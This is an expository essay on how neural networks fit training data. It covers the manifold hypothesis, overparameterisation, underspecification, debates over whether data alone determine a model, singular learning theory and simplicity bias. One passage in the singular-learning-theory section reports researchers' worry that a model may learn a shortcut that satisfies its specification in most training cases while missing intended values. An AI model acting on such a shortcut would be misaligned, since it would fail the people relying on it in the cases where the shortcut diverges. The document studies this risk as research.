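# Neural networks as flexible surfaces fitted to their training data: the manifold picture and overparameterisation

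## Data, parameters and what it means to fit a surface

In the manifold picture, an artificial neural network, the kind of computer model behind today's image recognisers, speech recognisers and chatbots, is a very flexible surface. Training gradually bends this surface until it passes through or close to a collection of examples. The examples lie in a thin, curved region of the space of possible inputs, called a manifold. Many researchers who think this way also conclude that a model's behaviour depends more on its training data than on the design of the network. The picture's ideas and terms come from geometry, statistics and optimisation theory, and a few of the terms, especially "landscape" and "interpolation", mean different things in different papers.

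### Networks as adjustable functions

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and gives out numbers. An image recogniser takes in the brightness of each pixel and gives out a score for each possible label. A language model takes in text, encoded as numbers, and gives out a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. In between, the network repeats one simple operation many times. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

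Bishop and Bishop (2024) explain in their textbook *Deep Learning Foundations and Concepts* that without the bend, a stack of layers collapses into a single linear transformation, so the surface stays flat however many layers it has. Adding the bend allows even a network with two layers of weights to approximate practically any continuous function, provided it has enough units. The theorems behind this result show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

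Training starts from random parameters and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ. A loss function condenses the network's errors on all the examples into one number. A common choice is the square loss,

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where w stands for all the parameters together and f(w; xᵢ) is the network's answer to input xᵢ. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly, and then moves all of them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

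w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The computer repeats this step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The fitted function, the "surface" of the picture, is the map from inputs to outputs that the network computes at the end of training.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They think networks are hard to understand because architecture (the layout of the units), data, objective and learning rule interact in complex ways.

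The purpose of lowering the training loss is generalisation, which is good performance on inputs that were absent from training. Practitioners measure it on examples they have held back. In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet points out that engineers can only fit a model to its training data and have no direct control over generalisation. A model that has learned accidental patterns in its training set will do well on the old examples and worse on new ones, a failure called overfitting. Theorists usually assume, for convenience, that the old and new inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution, but this is often false outside the laboratory.

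### A digit that slides and turns

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes. If each pixel can take 256 values, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, nearly all of which look like static.

Bishop and Bishop introduce manifolds with a set of images made by shifting and rotating a single handwritten digit within the frame. Each image is encoded as 784 numbers, but three are enough to identify it within the set, namely the digit's horizontal position, vertical position and angle. The data therefore have an ambient dimension of 784, the number of values in the encoding, and an intrinsic dimension of three, the number of independent ways in which the images vary.

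A manifold is a curve, a surface or some higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat when viewed closely enough. On the surface of a ball, for example, a small enough patch is nearly flat, and two coordinates locate any point on it. The images of the sliding, turning digit form a three-dimensional manifold. Near any one image, slight movements and turns behave like three straight axes, but further away the manifold bends sharply. If one image has the digit at the left of the frame and another has it at the right, averaging them pixel by pixel gives two faint grey digits, one on each side, whereas the image between them on the manifold has a single solid digit in the middle.

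The ambient dimension of 784 depends partly on the camera's resolution. If the same digit were photographed at 56 by 56 pixels, the ambient dimension would rise to 3,136, but the digit would still move in only three ways. Bishop and Bishop therefore call the number of pixels "an artefact of the image generation process". They also explain that methods that tile the whole input space with fixed building blocks need a number of blocks that grows exponentially with the ambient dimension, which makes them impractical for images. If the blocks can follow the manifold instead, one might expect the number to grow exponentially only with the intrinsic dimension.

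The manifold hypothesis extends the idea from this artificial set of images to natural data. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) states it as the claim that data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold, with examples including images of an object under changing light and the phonemes in speech signals. Real handwriting varies in more ways than the idealised digit, and *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives a range of 8 to 11 dimensions for handwritten 1s. Machine-learning researchers do not always use the word "manifold" strictly, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) explicitly says that it is a loose term in this context.

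An input that resembles the data is called on-manifold, and one displaced in a direction in which the data do not vary is called off-manifold. A copy of the digit rotated by an angle missing from the training set is still on-manifold, while a copy with grey specks scattered over one corner is off-manifold. The network produces an output for both because it accepts any list of 784 numbers, but if the training images were all clean, training never corrected its outputs for speckled ones.

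### The space of inputs and the space of parameters

Suppose the task is to predict the digit's angle, and the training set contains 1,000 of the shifted and rotated images, each labelled with its angle. We can picture each image as a point on a 784-dimensional floor and the network's output as a height above it. The fitted function is then a surface over the floor, which training has pulled towards the correct height above each of the 1,000 points. Shifting the digit without rotating it should leave the height unchanged, so of the three directions along the manifold, only rotation matters for this task.

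The loss landscape is a separate surface from the one fitted over the images. It has one horizontal axis for each parameter, and its height is the training loss. A network with 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 512 units and one output has 402,433 parameters, so its loss landscape has 402,433 horizontal axes. Each point in this parameter space sets every parameter and so defines an entire fitted function. Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss landscape, and each step changes the shape of the surface over the images.

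A model with one parameter is small enough to show both spaces at once. Let f(x; w) = wx, a straight line through the origin with slope w. Suppose we train it on one example, the input 1 with target 2. In the space of inputs, the fitted function is the line with slope 2. In the space of parameters, the loss is ½(w − 2)², a parabola whose lowest point is at w = 2. Adding a second example, the input 2 with target 2, adds the term ½(2w − 2)² to the loss. The lowest point moves to w = 1.2, and the fitted line becomes less steep. It now gives 1.2 for the input 1 and 2.4 for the input 2, so it misses both targets.

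In the formula for L, the parameters vary and the examples are constants. Each example contributes one term to the sum, so changing the dataset changes the loss landscape. The architecture also shapes the landscape, since it fixes the axes and the form of f. Simon and colleagues therefore describe the landscape as the joint product of architecture and training data.

Developers of large language models exploit this dependence. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on a broad corpus, typically a large body of text, in which the task is to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as well-answered questions. It starts from the parameters that pretraining produced and adjusts them to reduce the error on the new data.

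### Counting parameters against constraints

Fitting n examples exactly, with one output each, means solving n equations f(w; xᵢ) = yᵢ, where the unknowns are the m parameters in w. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, call the system over-parameterised when m is larger than n. They expect such a system to have exact solutions, generally a continuous family of them. The straight line above failed to hit two targets because it had one unknown and two equations. The angle-reading network has 402,433 unknowns and 1,000 equations, so it is heavily over-parameterised.

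With c outputs per example, n examples give n × c equations. One of the small networks in *Deep Learning with Python* has 512 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit, for a total of 407,050 parameters. It trains on 48,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That is more than eight parameters per image, but the ten outputs per image make 480,000 equations, so the network has fewer parameters than equations. However, classifying an image correctly only requires the correct digit's output to be the largest, which is much less demanding than matching ten target numbers. A surplus of parameters doesn't guarantee an exact fit either, since no number of parameters can fit one image that has two contradictory labels. The count is therefore best treated as a guide to whether a network is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit its training set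 exactly in many different ways. Liu and colleagues add that models with billions of parameters often train on datasets of comparable size, so a large model is not automatically overparameterised.

When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the starting point can determine which one gradient descent reaches. Adding a second parameter to the straight line gives f(x) = wx + b. If the only training example is input 1 with output 2, any pair with w + b = 2 fits perfectly. The gradient has equal components for w and b, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. Starting from w = 0 and b = 0, it stops at w = 1 and b = 1. Starting from w = 2 and b = −2, it stops at w = 3 and b = −1. Both lines pass through the training example, but for input 3 the first gives 4 and the second gives 8.

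The training data here permit several fits that behave differently on new inputs, a situation called underspecification. Which fit training reached depended on the starting point and on the way gradient descent moves w and b in step. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one fit over others that match the training data equally well. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, regards understanding inductive bias as the central statistical question about overparameterised models, because some perfect fits generalise well and others do not.

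Different parameter settings can produce the same function. If two hidden units in the same layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. Bishop and Bishop describe another symmetry in networks with tanh activation functions, where flipping the sign of a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. With M hidden units, sign flips alone give 2ᴹ settings that compute the same function. Underspecification requires fitted functions that differ on some input, so the existence of many parameter settings that fit the data does not establish it.

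### Two meanings of "interpolation"

In much of the theory of deep learning, to interpolate is to reach zero training error. Belkin uses the word this way, for fitting the data exactly even when they contain noise. In numerical analysis and ordinary speech, it means filling in values between known points. The two meanings are confused often enough that the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), apologises to readers looking for advice on drawing curves through points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, warn readers that they use the word for a geometric relation between a new input and the training inputs, not for zero training loss.

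From here on, "exact fit" means zero training error, and "interpolation" means only blending what a model learned at the training inputs around a new input. A model can do either without the other. A lookup table that stores the angles of all 1,000 digit images and returns zero for everything else fits exactly but never interpolates. A smooth curve that runs near noisy measurements without touching any of them interpolates without an exact fit. A network trained on the digit at 10 and 20 degrees that outputs 15 for an image halfway between is interpolating, whether or not it gets the two training angles exactly right.

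"Halfway between" those two images can mean two things. Along the manifold, the halfway image is the digit turned by 15 degrees. Along a straight line in pixel space, it is a smudged overlay of both. Chollet's textbook explains generalisation by interpolation along the manifold. Balestriero and colleagues use the straight-line definition, under which a new input counts as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of training inputs. The same network can therefore be interpolating under one definition but not the other.

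### The claims that make up the picture

The manifold picture includes the claims that natural data have a low intrinsic dimension, however many numbers it takes to encode them, and that networks are flexible enough to fit almost any data and gradient descent does fit them. An experiment in *Deep Learning with Python* with the 407,050-parameter network illustrates this flexibility. When the MNIST labels are shuffled at random, so that there is no relationship between images and labels to learn, the training loss still falls, but performance on held-back images does not improve.

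The remaining claim is that a model's behaviour follows the data. In the textbook's version, a model generalises more because of the natural structure of the data than because of any property of its own, and the best way to improve it is to train it on more or better data. This claim has the largest practical consequences, but it does not follow from the other two. Even if the data are as simple as a single point and the model is flexible enough to fit it perfectly, one line through that point may give 4 for the next input and another may give 8.

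## The view that the training data determine the model

People who think the data determine the model can accept that a single training example does not determine the next answer. They reply that real datasets hold far more structure than one example, and that large networks end up using that structure in much the same way, whatever their design. François Chollet makes a version of this argument in a textbook, James Betker made one in a blog post while working at OpenAI, and Quintin Pope brought one into a debate about the dangers of advanced AI, though their claims differ.

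### From shuffled labels to better data

In chapter 5 of the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet starts from the MNIST experiment with shuffled labels. He argues that a network that can fit meaningless labels can fit anything, so its ability to fit the real labels doesn't explain why it also classifies new images correctly. He adds that a network with enough parameters could even fit random labels on images of pure static, by storing each image separately like an entry in a dictionary. Yet the same kind of network does generalise when trained with real labels. Since only the data have changed, Chollet concludes that generalisation has "rather little to do with deep learning models themselves" and depends mainly on how information in the world is structured.

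Chollet illustrates that structure with handwritten digits. A slightly altered digit is still readable as the same digit. Any two digits are also connected by a path of intermediate images, each close to the one before. All of these images look like handwriting, although a few near the border between two classes may be ambiguous. Chollet thinks the same is true of faces, the shapes of trees, the human voice and even language.

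Gradient descent changes a network's continuous fitted function a little at a time. At first the function misses most of the pattern, and if training goes on long enough it memorises every accidental detail of the training set. Chollet argues that at some point in between, the function roughly follows the data manifold, so the network can interpolate a sensible answer for a new input that lies among the training inputs on the manifold. His example is a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. With 16 units in each hidden layer, its performance on held-back reviews began to worsen after four passes through the training data. With four units per layer it began to worsen after six passes, and with 512 units after only one. Engineers therefore stop training when performance on held-back examples peaks.

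Chollet writes that a network fully fitted to its training data "wouldn't generalize at all", but Belkin holds that some models that fit theirs exactly still generalise well. If Belkin is right, stopping training in time cannot fully explain why networks generalise.

The shuffled-label comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chollet draws. Shuffling leaves every image in the same place on the manifold and destroys only the relation between an image's position and its label. For a model to generalise, then, the labels must also change in an orderly way along the manifold. The comparison also does not vary the learner, which matters too. A lookup table filled with correctly labelled digits would fail on every new image, because it is not a smooth function that gives neighbouring images similar answers. Chollet grants that smoothness helps and that architectures can mirror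 the structure of their data.

He also compares what happens inside the network to uncrumpling paper. Someone lays a red sheet of paper on a blue one and crumples them together into a ball. Each sheet represents one class of data. Each layer of the network makes one simple movement, as fingers might, and a long series of movements smooths out the ball until red and blue are easy to separate. Here the paper is the data and the network is the pair of hands, whereas in the picture of a fitted surface the network is the flexible sheet. The two images are compatible because, once the early layers have flattened the data, the last layer needs only a very simple surface to give the right answers.

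In practice, this view implies that money spent on collecting data almost always brings a better return than money spent on improving the model. Chollet also recommends correcting labels, discarding uninformative measurements and, where possible, re-encoding the inputs. He illustrates re-encoding with the task of reading the time from a picture of a clock. The task needs a sizeable network if the inputs are raw pixels, but a simple learning algorithm is enough if they are the coordinates of the tips of the hands. If they are the angles of the hands, the task needs only rounding and a lookup, with no learning.

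Chollet illustrates the harm done by uninformative inputs with another MNIST experiment. He appended 784 random numbers to every image in one copy of the dataset and 784 zeros to every image in another. The network trained on the noisy copy scored about one percentage point lower on held-back images than the one trained on the copy with zeros. Both additions raise the ambient dimension, but only the random numbers add 784 directions in which the data vary. The noise does harm, as Chollet says, but one point is a small loss for data that no longer occupy a thin region. This suggests that a network can cope with many extra dimensions as long as the labels depend on only a few.

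Chollet also wants the training data to cover the whole manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. Taken literally, this requires a lot of data. MNIST's 48,000 training images include roughly 4,800 of each digit. If handwritten 1s vary in eight directions, the low end of the range given earlier, even a grid with three values per direction would need 3⁸ = 6,561 images. Networks still classify new digits well, so their accuracy must depend partly on whatever determines their outputs between the training images.

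### "The dataset, nothing else"

After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker (2023) reported in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that almost any network with enough parameters and training time "converges to the same point" as others trained on the same data. His examples were image generators. Some used convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and others used transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. Some were diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, and others were autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. He wrote that they all produced the same images once they were large enough.

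Betker inferred that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. On this view, the architecture, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and other settings are only ways of using computing power to approximate the data, and "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is really the name of a dataset.

This is a practitioner's observation, and Betker published no measurements with it. He does not name the datasets, count the models or say how he compared their images. "The same images" could mean that two generators give nearly identical pictures for the same request, or only that their pictures are alike in general style and content. The weaker reading is close to what one should expect anyway, because two models that reproduce the distribution of the same training data very accurately must resemble each other on inputs like those data. They could still respond quite differently to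 off-manifold inputs.

A 2025 essay, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, extends this view to the history of AI, linking four breakthroughs to new sources of data. It links image recognition to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures; language models to the text of the web; chatbots to people's ratings of answers; and reasoning models to "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, which can check an answer automatically. The essay suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer, some other architecture would have learned from the web instead.

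The essay's main technical example is a project to match BERT, an early transformer language model, with a different kind of network called a state-space model. The new network performed about as well on the same data. But this took the researchers about a year and hundreds of adjustments, so the case shows that a second good architecture exists, not that architectures are interchangeable. Counting verifiers as data also broadens the word's usual meaning, because a compiler that marks a model's attempts supplies a training signal but no fixed collection of examples to inspect beforehand. If "data" covered everything that shapes training, the claim that data determine the model would be true by definition.

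### Pope's argument about possible minds

In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly end humanity, said on a podcast that the space of possible minds is very wide and that all humans sit in one tiny corner of it. Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought this misleading. In his reply, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he applied the manifold picture to minds. He argued that real high-dimensional data cluster in thin, compact regions, and that the intelligences people can build in the near future will too.

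Pope argued that few of the many learning processes researchers have tried work well, and that choosing a process and a dataset leaves little freedom in the mind that results. The available datasets are also similar, since most consist of human text, much of it from a single archive of web pages called Common Crawl. He therefore expected AI systems to resemble humans more than the size of the space of possible minds suggests. He also expected architecture and optimiser to distinguish these systems less than the content of their data would, "since learning processes are much simpler than data".

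Pope's evidence included an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers. Training can therefore succeed using strikingly few directions, but it doesn't follow that separate training runs would all end up within the same 40 directions, and Pope's conclusion requires something like that.

A reader objected that a small space of possible minds is not reassuring by itself. If minds could vary in 40 ways but humans varied in only three, with the other 37 fixed, humans would still occupy the kind of corner Yudkowsky described. Pope replied that this was why he had stressed how little information architectures and optimisers contribute compared with training data. He said that training on human-like data had already made much progress towards human-like behaviour without copying the quirks of the brain.

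The argument's weak point is its assumption that whatever contains more information has more influence on the model. A description of an architecture and an optimiser may fit on a few pages, while a training corpus fills many disks, but a short instruction can have a large effect. Changing one character in the rule for gradient descent, from a minus sign to a plus, makes the model get worse at every step instead of better. The effect of a design choice therefore has to be measured and can't be inferred from the length of its description. Pope did accept that factors other than the data matter. Three months later, on the podcast AXRP, he said that the structure of the noise in an optimiser influences how a network generalises.

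### Data matter most, data alone matter, data make behaviour predictable

These arguments mix claims of different strength, which would have to predict different things.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data matter most | Changing the dataset alters behaviour more than the usual changes of architecture, size or optimiser | Two common architectures that differ more on one dataset than a single architecture does across two datasets |
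| Data alone matter | Large, fully trained networks with the same dataset behave alike, even on unfamiliar inputs | A repeatable difference due to architecture, optimiser or starting point |
| Data make behaviour predictable | Someone who knows the dataset, or a change to it, can forecast the resulting behaviour before training | Changes to the data with effects that informed people fail to foresee |

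Chollet holds that data matter most. He also says that a model contains both its data and the assumptions built into its architecture, and in *Deep Learning with Python* he says that success depends on the match between the two. In one of his examples, a forecasting problem, a densely connected network could not beat a trivial guess, while a recurrent network, which reads its inputs in order, generalised well from the same kind of data. So his claim can only mean that data matter most among architectures that already suit the task.

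Within that range, the claim has measured support. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved at various points in training. For each one they compared the loss on general text, Lₓ, with the loss on another text collection or on benchmark questions, Lᵧ. The points for each training setup lay close to a curve,

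Lᵧ ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ,

where Eₓ and Eᵧ are the lowest losses that models trained on that dataset can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the points. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model, barely moved it, and neither did changes of size or optimiser settings. Two models with the same data and the same training loss should therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks. The curve does not show how much computation each design needs to reach a given loss, so architecture may still decide how good a model becomes on a fixed budget. Some published models also strayed from the curve for their dataset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that the reason is a design choice, the sharing of weights between the first and last layers.

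Models with the same average loss could still differ in which text they predict well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the gap in loss between two pieces of text stays the same from model to model. If one model has losses of 2 and 5 on two words, for example, a better one might have losses of 1.7 and 4.7, which keeps the gap at 3. They trained language models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and five other optimisers, using the same starting parameters and the same stream of text. After 2,000 steps, the pattern of losses under each of the other five agreed with the pattern under Adam at above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Moderate changes of architecture also preserved the pattern, but training on text from a different source could change it.

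That is good evidence that data matter most in determining which text is hard for language models to predict, but weaker evidence that only data matter. The comparison used averages over batches of text, in which disagreements about single words can cancel out. The networks trained with different optimisers also had quite different parameters and internal activity, so if they converged to "the same point", they did so only in their pattern of errors.

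Pope comes closest to claiming that data make behaviour predictable. He wrote that progress in giving models a particular behavioural tendency roughly follows the amount of available data that demonstrate it. Researchers could check this by counting demonstrations of a behaviour in a corpus and then measuring how readily models acquire it.

Such forecasts could fail even if the data alone determined the model. The fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file depends only on the file, yet nobody can predict it without running the function. Forecasts can also succeed when the data do not determine the model. In the earlier example of the line f(x) = wx + b, with a single training example at input 1, raising the target from 2 to 3 adds half a unit to both w and b. The output for input 3 rises from 4 to 6 if training starts at w = 0 and b = 0, and from 8 to 10 if it starts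 at w = 2 and b = −2. Someone who knew only the data and the training rule could forecast the rise of 2 exactly, but not whether the new output would be 6 or 10.

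## Two rival views: the learner chooses the fit, or the network learns procedures

Chollet, Betker and Pope all explain a model's behaviour mainly by its data. Two rival accounts give the data less weight. According to the first, many different fits are consistent with the data, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it reaches. According to the second, a trained network contains procedures for working out its answers, and "a surface through points" describes those procedures at the wrong level. The accounts overlap, and some researchers hold both.

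### From data to behaviour in several steps

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, accept that patterns in the training data ultimately shape what a model does, but they split this influence into steps. The data shape the loss landscape, which guides training. Training builds the features and algorithms that the network uses to compute its answers, and this internal structure determines how the model responds to new inputs. Someone who edits the dataset controls only the start of this process.

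Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this view to AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Developers try to align language models by fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour, or by training them towards answers that people preferred. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider most such methods indirect because they work by reshaping the training data. They compare the work to industrial chemistry, but a chemist knows what the product will be, while an AI developer can forecast a model's loss but not its exact properties.

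Underspecification is one reason for the uncertainty, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a less obvious one. Even if the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the data, training may produce a simpler behaviour that fits slightly worse. Their argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same function.

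### The trade-off between accuracy and complexity

Singular learning theory is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a probability for every setting, called the prior, and raises or lowers each one according to how well that setting predicts the examples. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n ℓ(w)),

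where φ(w) is the prior and ℓ(w) is the average loss. The probability of a whole region of parameter space is the total over all the settings in it. A region can therefore have a high probability because its best settings have very low loss, or because it contains a great many settings with fairly low loss.

A model with one parameter shows how to measure the second advantage. Suppose the loss near the best setting, w = 0, is w². The settings with a loss below 0.0001 then run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. In general, for small ε, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. If each of d parameters has a separate effect on the loss, λ is d/2. Redundant parameters lower it, so λ can be thought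 of as half the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses.

For the region around a solution u, the theory gives a score,

n · ℓ(u) + λ(u) · log n,

plus smaller terms, where log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lower score has the higher probability. The first term grows in proportion to the number of examples and the second grows much more slowly, so accuracy wins in the end, though it can take a long time.

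Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.001 higher than a complex one's, and its λ is 50 lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the simple solution has the better score when 0.001n is less than 50 log n.

| Examples | Simple solution's extra cost from errors | Its saving from lower complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | Almost tied |
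| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Complex |

The odds begin to favour the complex solution at about 670,000 examples. They shift abruptly because the scores are exponents, and some 11,000 examples later they reach about 22,000 to one.

A loss gap of 0.001 could come from a rule with a rare exception. If the exception occurs once in 10,000 examples and getting it wrong adds 10 to the loss on that example, ignoring it raises the average loss by 0.001. With a λ gap of 50, a Bayesian learner would see the exception about 67 times before it favoured the solution that includes it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that human values contain many such exceptions, and that a model could learn a shortcut that complies with its specification in most training cases.

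The simpler solution isn't always the dangerous one, though. In experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers, the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised the training tasks. Training approached the general solution first and ended at the memorised one, so further training on the same data improved the fit but made the model worse at generalising.

### Whether gradient descent follows the same rule

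The theorem behind the score applies to Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with gradient descent, which follows a single path through parameter space. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that taking more steps changes which solutions gradient descent favours in the same way that seeing more examples changes which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. The transformer experiments fit this pattern. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in ordinary training.

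*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) may help connect the two views. It analyses gradient descent with random noise added at each step, once the parameters have reached settings with the lowest possible loss. The parameters then drift towards the more singular regions, where more directions leave the loss unchanged, rather than wandering evenly among those settings. The pull becomes extremely strong near these regions. In practical training, the noise comes from using small batches of examples, and it may not behave the same way.

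Networks trained in the usual way provide further evidence. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest message that describes a dataset. The first part of the message describes a rule, and the second describes whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a crude rule gives the shortest message, but with more data, a complicated rule shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order this account predicts. More data could help by ruling out a trivial shortcut, or do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

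The hypothesis cannot hold for every task. In the discussion under his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, short programs whose outputs no fast test can distinguish from random ones. A Bayesian learner with a large enough network would find such a function quickly, since some setting of the weights encodes it. If gradient descent could find the function in a reasonable time, it could also break modern cryptography. It is still uncertain how closely the two kinds of learning agree on ordinary images and text.

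The figure of 670,000 illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, even for a Bayesian learner. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the terms left out of the score may be enormous for a network with many parameters and a finite dataset.

### Why a low λ need not mean a simple function

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, raises a more basic objection. A low λ means that many nearby parameter settings fit almost equally well, but the function they compute may not be simple in the ordinary sense. One could build a learner with many redundant ways to represent a complicated curve and few ways to represent a straight line. This learner would generalise badly, even though singular learning theory would apply to it.

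As an example, Skalse offered a 15-parameter model that fits polynomials. Daniel Murfet, who later co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, wasn't sure that the example worked but agreed that such a learner could exist. He thought the theory came close to explaining how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, but said it was still unexplained why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He thought the theory was mainly valuable at that point for explaining how structure emerges during training.

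The theory leaves open which functions take up most of a neural network's parameter space. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this on a problem small enough to analyse fully. Their networks mapped seven binary digits to a zero or a one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers. Training on 64 of them leaves 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to fill in the rest, and only one is entirely correct.

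Before any training, they drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Functions whose lists of answers compress well came up far more often than the others. The probability of a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K(f), the compressed length of its list, staying below about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. A network is therefore biased towards simple functions before it sees any data.

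Mingard and colleagues then varied the strength of this bias, which earlier researchers had rarely managed. In networks with tanh units, spreading the random starting weights more widely makes simple functions less dominant. They trained networks with a narrow spread and networks with a spread eight times as wide until both fitted the same 64 examples exactly. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the wider spread made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fitted the examples did no better than chance.

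The widely spread networks were still strongly biased towards simplicity, producing the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. But the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity, so these networks still produced mostly complicated functions. In the networks with the narrow spread, the bias almost cancelled this growth, so simple functions kept a fair share of the total. For a network to generalise, then, its bias towards simplicity has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

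For these small networks, the experiment refutes the claim that the data alone determine the model. With the same examples and architecture, changing the starting weights changed the answers to new inputs. The experiment is weaker evidence about large language models, which have far more data and a much messier task.

The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* cites an earlier comparison, across many datasets and architectures, in which gradient descent reached each function as often as a Bayesian learner would, to a first approximation. A reviewer of Skalse's earlier post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* says training behaves roughly as if someone drew random weights repeatedly until a draw fit the data. If so, most of the inductive bias comes from the architecture and the starting weights, and the optimiser adds little.

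However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any method of prediction favours functions that are simple by some measure. Calling a network's bias "simplicity" therefore leaves open the useful question of which kinds of data suit that network's measure.

### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the success of overparameterised networks needs no new theory. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, which allows every function but penalises some more than others. A hard bias instead rules some functions out, as when an engineer allows only straight lines.

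Wilson's running example is a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, whose training loss includes a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as a constant of the same size. When the data lie on a straight line, the penalty favours that line, although countless wigglier curves also pass through every point. When the data are complicated, the fit uses the higher terms. Wilson tested a penalised polynomial of degree 15 on three problems with training sets of various sizes. It matched or outperformed both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15.

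The same penalty would also select a single line in the earlier example, where f(x) = wx + b has one training example with input 1 and output 2. Of the lines that fit exactly, the one with the smallest penalty gives about 3.3 for input 3 when γ is 2, and about 2.4 when γ is 10. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the learner.

To show that a preference of this kind can guarantee good results, Wilson uses a theorem that is decades old. Give every possible model h a probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

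error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

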